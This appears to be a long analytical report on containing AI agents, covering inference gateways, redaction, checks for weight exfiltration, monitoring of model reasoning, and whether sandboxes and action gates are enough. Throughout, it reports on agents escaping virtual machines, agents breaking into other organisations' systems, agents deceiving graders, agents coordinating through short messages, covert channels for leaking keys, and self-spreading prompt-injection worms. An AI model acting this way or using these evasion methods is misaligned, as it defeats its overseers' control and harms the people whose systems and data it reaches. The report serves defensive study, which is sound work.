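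Cohere lists four remaining risks. Attackers might extract secrets through hardware side channels, such as timing or cache behaviour, or by physically probing the chips. The company that runs the machines can still stop the service. An observer can still see when messages pass, how large they are and which model the customer is calling. Attestation would not defeat McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers, because they needed only sizes and times to recognise a conversation's topic.

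The customer can use only models whose makers offer such a service. The service also conflicts with the way some providers watch for misuse. Anthropic, for example, requires that conversations with its most capable models be kept for 30 days, and a provider that can't read the conversations would need some other method.

### Routing calls through a gateway

An inference gateway is a program that receives the agent's inference calls, checks or changes them, and forwards them to the provider. The provider still receives the conversation, but the gateway is meant to prevent the agent from using the provider's address for anything other than inference calls.

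OpenShell's routing works like this:

1. Outside the sandbox, the operator stores the provider's API key and chooses one model.
2. The harness sends its inference call to a local address, inference.local. It needs no real key and can send a placeholder.
3. OpenShell's router compares the request with a short list of permitted types. For Anthropic, the list has a single entry, the request that sends messages to a model. For OpenAI and compatible services, it covers text generation and looking up the available models. The router refuses anything else.
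4. The router removes the credential that came with the request, along with every header that isn't on a list for that provider.
5. It adds the stored key, replaces the requested model with the operator's choice and forwards the request.

These rules would have stopped the Cowork upload, because the router doesn't forward file uploads to Anthropic. A planted script can't make inference calls on an attacker's account, because the router replaces the attacker's key with the operator's. The agent is never given the provider key, so it can't leak it.

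The routing rules apply only to the local address. If an operator also allows Anthropic's or OpenAI's public address in the sandbox's ordinary network policy, a script can bypass these rules by connecting to that address directly with any key. OpenShell blocks all destinations by default, and each exception names both an address and the program that may contact it, according to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026).

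Provider-run tools are a bigger gap. The documented checks cover a request's type, credentials, headers and model, but not the list of tools inside it. A script could presumably use a permitted inference call to have Anthropic's servers fetch a web page. OpenShell also forwards the anthropic-beta header to Anthropic, which turns on features still in testing. To close this gap, the gateway would have to remove provider-run tools from each request or refuse requests that list them.

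Despite its name, the "privacy router" has no documented step that removes private text from the conversation, so the signing key would pass through the gateway with the rest of the configuration file.

A gateway costs much less than buying hardware for a large model, but it restricts how people work. Every sandbox on an OpenShell gateway uses the same provider and model. By default, the router times out calls after 60 seconds, and operators may have to raise that limit for long reasoning. The permitted request types also don't seem to include the persistent connection that Codex now uses. Codex would therefore have to go back to resending the whole conversation, which is slower but easier to inspect.

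### Controlling what the conversation contains

A gateway that decrypts inference calls can also change their text. In the login bug example, it could replace the signing key with a placeholder such as SECRET_1 before forwarding the first call. Narasimha's design removes secrets earlier, in the tool that reads the file. Redaction at the gateway also covers text that the user pastes in and output from tools that don't remove secrets themselves.

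The gateway has to replace a given secret with the same placeholder every time. Otherwise the model might treat one secret as several, and the text would no longer match the provider's prompt cache.

Sometimes the agent needs to use a secret that the model shouldn't receive, for instance to run a test that signs a cookie. Local software can replace a placeholder, such as SECRET_1, with the real value when it carries out the command. But it must first check where the value is going. Otherwise a planted instruction could get the agent to send SECRET_1 to a stranger, and the software would substitute the real key.

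Redaction is reliable for values the operator can list in advance, such as keys and passwords. It is much less reliable for a client's name or an unannounced merger, which can be referred to in many ways. It also can't protect the source code, which the model needs for its work.

Labels can help with that kind of data by letting the operator decide which model receives it. If a confidential file makes a conversation too sensitive for the hosted model, a harness could send the rest of the conversation to a local model instead of stopping. It couldn't simply switch back, because the local model's answers might repeat what was in the file. In OpenShell, this would require a second gateway, because each gateway serves a single model.

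Size limits, like limits on the number of actions, protect large collections of data far better than small secrets. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes of English text, enough to hold the 64-character signing key more than 6,000 times. If the operator allowed one megabyte of new text a day, an agent would need ten days to send out ten megabytes of source code, but it could send the key in its first call. The limit should count only new text, because a harness that resends the conversation with every call would otherwise use up its allowance on repeated text.

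A stricter option is to send the model only fixed fields. For example, a company that uses a hosted model to assign support tickets to teams could have local software send only a product code, an error code and the customer's type of contract, instead of the customer's message. With 64 products, 128 errors and four contracts, each call would carry at most log₂(64 × 128 × 4) = 15 bits of chosen content. The company can work out exactly what the provider learns from those fields. However, the model has less information and will probably make more mistakes, and a coding agent can't work this way.

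### Checking replies by running the model again

Redaction and gateways protect what the customer sends, but an attacker who controls a provider's inference server could also steal data through what it sends back. The attacker could hide the model's weights or other customers' prompts in the choice of words in ordinary replies. The provider can't close this channel, because the server has to send replies.

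*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the model connection by running the model again on a trusted machine. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and find which token the server should have picked.

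The provider logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate server checks a random sample. Checking a reply takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process all of a finished text at once instead of producing it one token at a time. It also takes far less time than a cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly, which requires hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model the size of Llama 2.

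Honest servers don't always match the trusted copy. Processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so when two tokens are almost tied, either may win. In the tests, this affected about 2% of tokens. The checker therefore accepts a small set of tokens, *A*ₜ, at each position *t*. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to stay inside these sets, which limits the hidden message to

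Σₜ log₂ |*A*ₜ| bits.

The attacker can hide nothing at a position where only one token is acceptable, because log₂ 1 = 0. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the attacker can hide about 10 bits in a 500-token reply, compared with 500 bits if every position allowed two.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, the method cut the information an attacker could smuggle out by more than 99.5%. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a server that generates millions of tokens.

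False alarms were a serious problem in a later test. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) set an alarm to go off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous. For each of the four models tested, the alarm went off in at least 98% of the honest streams of 250 replies. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine results from many tokens, and the test shows why that choice matters, though this rule is only one way to use their method.

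Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine weak evidence from many replies instead. They first measure how often honest replies contain a mismatch that is hard to blame on rounding, and take a cautious upper estimate, *q*. The evidence against the server starts at 1. After each reply, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and λ is 1. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 1.8, and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. If a fifth of the replies have mismatches, as expected, the average factor is exactly 1. If half of them do, the evidence typically reaches 200 after about 29 replies, and the monitor raises an alarm.

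The full method averages seven of these calculations, each for a different size of mismatch. With an alarm threshold of 200, the chance of ever flagging an honest server is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and the server's software resemble those used for the initial measurements.

The monitor caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed all of them over 250 replies, even when they leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking the 256-bit signing key would take only about 8,400. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that their method can slow the theft of a model but can't prevent the leak of a small secret.

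Checking replies protects against a tampered server but not against the model itself. If the model hides a message in its answer, the trusted copy will produce the same answer and the two will match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case. They also assume that the logs and the checking server are secure, and that the attacker has no other way to send information out, such as through the timing of replies.

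The method mainly suits providers, because customers of a closed model have no copy of it to run. A customer who pays a company to host an open-weight model could check a sample of replies if the host disclosed its seeds. This check would also expose a router that had altered those replies.

Providers can also cap the total data leaving their systems. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "egress bandwidth controls" among the measures it had introduced to protect its model weights from criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic may have changed these limits since then. They apply to data leaving Anthropic, so they don't limit what a customer's agent sends to Anthropic.

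### Reading the model's reasoning

The provider can use the model connection to watch for trouble instead of narrowing it. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may spot a harmful plan before the agent carries it out.

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers all tool use. By November, OpenAI said it was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including all internal tool use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

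OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the monitors examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. They look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI also ran its monitors on records of the incident. It concluded that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on July 19. OpenAI had already been monitoring many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it had not turned the monitors on for these tests.

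This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI, which built the monitors and had already studied the incident. For its wider review of past runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. A new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff let a test continue after responders found agents exchanging messages.

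The agents in this incident were unusually easy to read. OpenAI found that they were "highly explicit" in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automatic graders, and found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. But a model can make a choice without writing down why, or explain it in wording too odd to interpret. In work that Anwar and colleagues cite, training models against an overseer taught them to hide information, so a provider that penalizes all the bad reasoning its monitor finds could make the monitor less useful.

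Customers of closed models usually can't monitor the full reasoning themselves, because the provider encrypts it. They can monitor only the summary and the tool calls. Someone who runs an open-weight model locally can read everything, but has to use a weaker model.

OpenAI also tested an optional Codex mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions. Using a set of records from the incident, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Customers can use it without access to the agent's full reasoning, but it reviews only the action the agent is about to take, while the reasoning may reveal a plan several steps earlier.

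Neither kind of monitoring keeps data from the provider. The provider's monitor also has to read the conversation, and customers who use attested inference are paying to prevent that.

### Which leaks each option addresses

Operators can combine these options. For a hosted coding agent, a gateway that removes provider-run tools and redacts known secrets is the most practical starting point because it needs no new hardware and no help from the provider.

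| Option | Provider reads the conversation | Uploads to a stranger's account | Provider-run tools contact outside sites | Router rewrites replies | Observer measures sizes and times | Model leaks through its own text or actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local inference | Prevents | Prevents, if the network policy blocks hosted models | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents outside the operator's network | No effect |
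| Attested inference | Prevents, if the hardware is sound | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Prevents | No effect | No effect |
| Inference gateway | No effect | Prevents | Prevents only if it checks the list of tools | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Redaction | Protects the secrets it recognises | No effect | Keeps recognised secrets out of the model's queries | No effect | No effect | Keeps recognised secrets out of the model's text |
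| Fixed formats | Limits to a known number of bits | No effect | Limits what a query can contain | No effect | Reduces, if all messages have the same length | Limits what the model can reveal |
| Re-running the model | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects, if the customer has the model and the seeds | No effect | No effect, but limits a compromised server |
| Monitoring of reasoning | No effect | May detect | May detect | No effect | No effect | May detect |

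## Is checking actions enough for more capable agents?

One argument for checking actions is that other safeguards work poorly when a harmful instruction comes from the user. In one exercise, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs after the employee pasted in the instruction. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented this, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach. Asking users for approval is a poor substitute because they accept about 93% of prompts. Experienced users also approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they interrupt the agent more.

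Limits like these work however persuasive the instruction is, but they are enough on their own only if five premises are true. The table gives an example of how each premise could fail while an agent fixes the login bug, and shows whether running the model on the operator's own hardware would prevent that failure.

| Premise | How it could fail | Would a local model prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Every harmful effect crosses a checked channel | A provider-run search sends out the signing key, or a program outside the sandbox runs a file the agent wrote | The search, yes; the file, no |
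| Nobody at or beyond the provider works for the agent or an attacker | Someone with access to the provider's servers copies the key | Yes |
| The gate and the isolation withstand the agent | The agent breaks out of its virtual machine | No |
| The gate can tell harmful effects from legitimate ones | The gate permits an edit that makes the service accept expired cookies | No |
| What leaks through permitted choices is too little to matter | The agent spells out the key through the pages it fetches | No |

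A local model removes the outside connection, so the last column shows how much of the problem comes from leaving that connection open. The premise about the provider depends entirely on the open connection. The premise about checked channels depends on it partly, because provider-run tools act from the provider's side and the sizes of encrypted replies can carry signals. Closing the connection would not reduce the other three problems.

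### Does every harmful effect cross a checked channel?

A boundary around the whole agent covers far more than a list of approved commands. In March 2026, the security company PromptArmor got Snowflake's Cortex agent to run malware through a type of command that Cortex treated as safe to run without human approval. Willison distrusts lists of approved commands for this reason and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do. A gate at a virtual machine's boundary works on the same assumption.

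But an action inside the boundary can also cause harm outside it. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research, published by Pillar Security in July, in which a coding agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program on the host later ran. The gate can stop this only when the agent writes the file, and that write may look like ordinary work. An operator can run builds and tests inside the sandbox too, and have someone review the agent's files before other programs use them. These measures prevent the problem only if the operator knows which programs on the host read those files.

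Permitted servers are harder to deal with. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* warns that untrusted code needs only one overlooked network path to escape. Vercel's own sandbox runs code in a Firecracker microVM, a virtual machine with deliberately few features to attack, and enforces its firewall on the host, where the code can't change it. In August, the company invited researchers to break the sandbox in a $1 million challenge, according to Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox*.

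On October 12, six weeks after the challenge ended, the security company AIR disclosed a way to get data out of the sandbox. The sandbox contacted only an approved server, but this made the server send a request carrying the data to an attacker's machine. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the flaw very hard to patch and said Vercel didn't yet know how it would do so. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

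The firewall checked the first connection, but it had no control over what the approved server did next. An operator can shorten the list of approved servers, or remove the problem by blocking all network access. As long as any server is on the list, the premise depends on machines that the operator doesn't run.

An agent can also do harm through its words, without using any tool. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. People act on the answers they get, so an answer is itself an action. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warned that an AI under test might have an incentive to talk its developers and operators into doing dangerous things.

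*How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered*, a 2022 post, applies the same concern to the tools researchers use to study a model. Each new channel of information from the AI to the researchers gives the AI another way to manipulate them, and the post argues that this risk may outweigh what they learn. That seems too pessimistic about today's models, whose reasoning has given investigators much useful evidence, but the warning is fair for any plan in which staff read an agent's reasoning to decide whether to trust it.

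KAIROS does not check the agent's answers, but an operator could, for example by requiring people to use the sandbox to run any commands the agent suggests. People would then have to follow that rule even when the agent gave them a plausible reason not to.

Greater capability weakens this premise, because a better agent will find more of the overlooked paths and will probably be more persuasive. Greater capability makes no difference where a path is actually closed, as when an agent has no network connection and so can't send a request.

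### Can the operator count on the provider?

A company that already keeps its source code with a cloud provider may reasonably accept a model provider under contract too. The model provider could lose its business if it misuses customers' data, and customers can keep their most valuable secrets out of the conversation. For the login bug, a developer who removes the signing key and trusts the provider with the code has probably done enough.

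The premise depends on the provider's security as well as its intentions. The provider has to keep attackers off its servers, and the customer's gate does not help with that. The company would have to rely equally on any router or search service that handles the conversation.

Capability matters here because the attacker on the provider's servers could be an agent. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts that by July 19 OpenAI's agents had administrator rights on one of the company's research clusters and were reading its cloud secrets. A research cluster is different from the servers that answer customers, but if a provider's own models can take over its systems, the provider could end up working for an attacker without any employee choosing to. As models improve, assuming that the provider does not collude therefore also means assuming that it can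 contain its own agents.

A local model removes this dependence. It is also somewhat easier to contain, since the best open-weight models are some months behind. That advantage may not last. If Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking skills holds, models that anyone can download will match the hacking models of August 2026 by early 2027.

### Can the gate and the isolation withstand the agent?

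The standard isolation software in Anthropic's products has a good record with agents doing ordinary work, but isolation did much worse in a test where the agent was trying to get out.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how one of the security company's engineers gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber a simple challenge, to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The engineer used the type of virtual machine they would normally use as a sandbox, and credits the model with three escapes:

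1. After about an hour, the model attacked the host through a flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. The attack crashed the computer before it could finish, but the engineer is confident that a little more work would have fixed that.
2. The engineer installed every available update. The model then got out by combining two flaws that the developers of one component had already fixed, although the fixes had not reached the engineer's version of Linux.
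3. The engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from its newest source code. Working for about 12 hours with almost no help, the model found several unknown flaws and used three of them, along with one known flaw, to escape again.

The engineer also tried the model against Firecracker. The model froze the computer but did not escape, though the engineer thinks it might have with more time.

These conditions favoured the agent in some ways. The engineer had told it to escape. Its harness ran on the host, so a crash inside the virtual machine didn't end its work, though this setup is not unusual, since Cowork's harness also runs on the host. The host also had some protections against processor flaws turned off, but the model failed to turn that into a reliable attack.

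Ordinary containers are a weaker barrier than virtual machines because they share the host's operating-system kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested whether frontier models could escape from containers and concluded that escape is a real risk. The researchers published 18 of their scenarios so that others can test new models.

The choice of virtual machine therefore matters a great deal for KAIROS, whose guarantees assume that nothing escapes. Hempel and colleagues use a third product, Cloud Hypervisor, which the Trail of Bits test did not include. Anderson's standard would require complete verification of the Linux kernel on which such machines usually run, and no one has done that.

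Some security experts reply that the famous escapes of 2026 are better evidence of companies' carelessness than of the models' abilities. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that a 2025 open-weight model with suitable tools could have escaped OpenAI's sandbox and attacked most networks, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Green largely agrees, and thinks the AI companies have contained their models so badly that nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame.

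Anthropic's own incidents support that reply. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had connected it to the real internet. It did not break any isolation to reach those systems. In one case it uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, according to Willison. A weaker model would have had the same access and probably done less damage, so greater capability makes such mistakes more harmful even when it doesn't cause them.

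Whether an agent can escape its sandbox is also a separate question from whether it will try. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude will try, using a set of more than 1,700 scenarios called Siren. Each scenario gives Claude a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, but seldom went on to misuse what they found. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the latest models misused credentials or files in 0.6% to 1.6% of tests, compared with 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

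O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried some simple remedies. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model, gave it a way to report weaknesses, and had a separate check review its actions before they ran. With such measures, models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. If the original rate was one third, a 96% reduction would still leave about 1.3%. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions in sandboxes this weak and this tempting would have over 130 in which the model reached outside, though most real sessions offer far less temptation.

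The results are good news for companies using Claude for ordinary work. But they provide little evidence about a model that is hostile or under an attacker's control, which is the kind of model isolation has to contain. The large difference between Mythos 5 and its successors also shows that good behaviour depends on the particular model, so an operator would have to check again with each new release.

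Greater capability most directly threatens the premise that an agent cannot escape its virtual machine. The best hacking models can already escape an ordinary virtual machine, at least when told to. Firecracker has withstood one test. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and Trail of Bits reported unpatched flaws from its test to the developers. But the second escape in that test relied on flaws whose fixes were available but not yet installed, so finding flaws faster helps only operators who also update faster. Trail of Bits recommends quick updates, fewer features and permissions, active monitoring, limits on how long an agent can work, and a fresh environment for each use.

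### Can the gate tell harm from ordinary work?

An agent can do harm without escaping its sandbox if the gate permits the harmful action. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents had internet access and never broke out of their sandboxes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the institute found 19 actions outside the tests' intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. A gate that allows internet access would let such a message through.

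The industry coalition CoSAI describes a milder case, in which an agent for gym reservations had permissions that specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a particular user, action, resource and condition, and requiring that an agent never pass on more authority than it received. This would fix the gym agent, because there is a record of which reservation belongs to which user. It would help less with the login bug, because the weakened cookie check and the correct repair are both edits to the same file, and a rule confining the agent to that file would allow either one.

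Results on benchmarks such as AgentDojo, where KAIROS stopped most attacks, give the premise some support. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to judge actions before they run, stops about 83% of overeager actions. That rate is useful against occasional mistakes but much less so against an agent that keeps trying. If an agent attempts ten such actions and the classifier judges each independently, it has about a 16% chance of stopping all ten.

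In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. As Willison describes it, the attacker's files changed what ordinary-looking code did when Claude ran it in the same folder, so the attack worked without Claude following any planted instructions. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison and Rehberger conclude that an agent working unattended needs a sandbox with restricted network access, whatever other checks are in place.

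Green thinks no improvement in sandboxes will remove the problem of judgement. Agents are useful because they take in information and act on it, so a sandbox always needs an opening, and someone has to inspect everything that passes through it. Agents produce far too much for people to read. When Anthropic looked for past incidents, its first, smaller search missed one of the four cases, so it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this turned up.

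The inspector will therefore usually be another model, probably a cheaper and less capable one. Green argues that this brings back the problem containment was supposed to avoid, because the operator now has to trust the inspector. The inspector may also side with the agent it is checking. Green notes that when investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, it often "uncritically" took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

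This argument is strongest against designs in which the guard has the final say. Hempel and colleagues expect the oracle in KAIROS to be wrong sometimes, so they don't let it overturn a refusal. The guard also doesn't always need to match the agent's intelligence. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent does the hard work of finding a proof, and a simple program checks it. But someone must first write down what counts as harm, which is easy for a spending limit and very hard for a rule like "don't weaken the login code".

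More capable agents are harder for the gate to check, because they take on longer tasks with more choices and can build an attack from steps that are each legitimate. Better models can also serve as better guards, so the premise that checking actions is enough may not weaken as steadily as the premise about isolation. Whether it holds depends on the gap in capability between the agent and its guard, and operators who choose a cheap guard widen that gap.

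### Is the remaining leak small enough?

The limit on how much an agent can reveal through permitted choices depends only on how many choices it makes and how many options each one offers, so greater capability doesn't raise it. This is the strongest part of the case for checking actions when the asset is large, such as model weights.

The operator has to count correctly, however, and a better agent may find differences that the operator overlooked. Missing half of the options leaks only one extra bit per choice, but missing some of the agents is much worse. Suppose 256 agents have all seen the 256-bit signing key, and a strict gate lets each make one request, to either of two permitted pages. If each agent knows which bit of the key is its own, it can signal that bit by its choice of page. An outsider who sees all the requests and can tell which agent made each one can then read the whole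 key. A limit for each agent would not prevent this, so companies that run agents in large groups need a limit for the whole group.

It is better to give the agent placeholders instead of real keys and passwords, as a Deno sandbox that Willison describes already does. The premise is still weak for short facts that the agent must know to do its work.

Small messages can also do harm by coordinating agents. Green cites an agent in the Hugging Face case that had judged an attack "clearly unethical" but changed course when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The two had a long shared history of messages, so those two letters conveyed a lot. Only an extremely tight limit on the number of bits would block a signal that short.

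### Obedient agents in separate sandboxes

Green's main worry is that every agent could stay in its sandbox and still follow orders from the wrong person. A malicious message could tell an agent to do something harmful and then forward the message to other agents. The message would then be a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. OpenAI's agents had already changed one another's behaviour through notes on a shared package server. Green asks what would happen if personal AI assistants exchanged such notes through email and shared documents.

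Green's example is Muse, Meta's personal agent. It runs in a container and has no access to the user's credentials. Classifiers outside the container assess its actions, and a separate component with fixed rules makes the final decision. Green admires the design but still expects a worm to hit it eventually, because the classifiers must decide which requests are legitimate. Green compares this with spam filtering, where defenders have been losing for 30 years.

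No one has reported such a worm in the wild, but part of the mechanism works in tests. OpenAI has released evidence that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves. After Anthropic's red-team exercise, someone shared the working malicious prompt in the company's Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the conversation so that staff would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

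A gate can treat messages from other agents like messages from any stranger. KAIROS, for example, would hold an action whose address or command came only from an email sent by another agent until the oracle approved it. That should slow a worm considerably. But people will want their assistants to act on some messages from other assistants, for instance to arrange a meeting. The attacks that got past KAIROS most often involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and a worm could travel in such a document.

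Closing the model connection would not stop this worm either. Its messages would arrive and leave as ordinary email, and agents running local models could spread them just as well.

### Where the positions differ

Few people who build these systems claim that checking actions is enough. Anthropic puts hard limits first because any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail, and it wants other defences to overlap with those limits. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents both to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

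Hempel and colleagues make a more exact claim. They guarantee confinement but not authorization, and only under stated assumptions. Their reasoning remains valid for more capable agents, but those assumptions become harder to satisfy.

OpenAI has added monitors that read its models' reasoning. An engineer on its agent security team, whom Green quotes, says the company can't simply seal everything up because thousands of researchers keep changing the training environments, and any change can undo an assumption the security depends on.

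Green describes a wider dispute between security specialists, who want better containment, and alignment researchers, who expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to escape any containment and so want agents that don't try. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, also look for a middle ground. The evidence from 2026 favours the security specialists' account of what went wrong, since weak sandboxes and misconfigured tests explain much of it. There is less support for the view that better containment would be enough. It would have stopped many of these agents, but it would not help a gate recognise a harmful edit to the login code.
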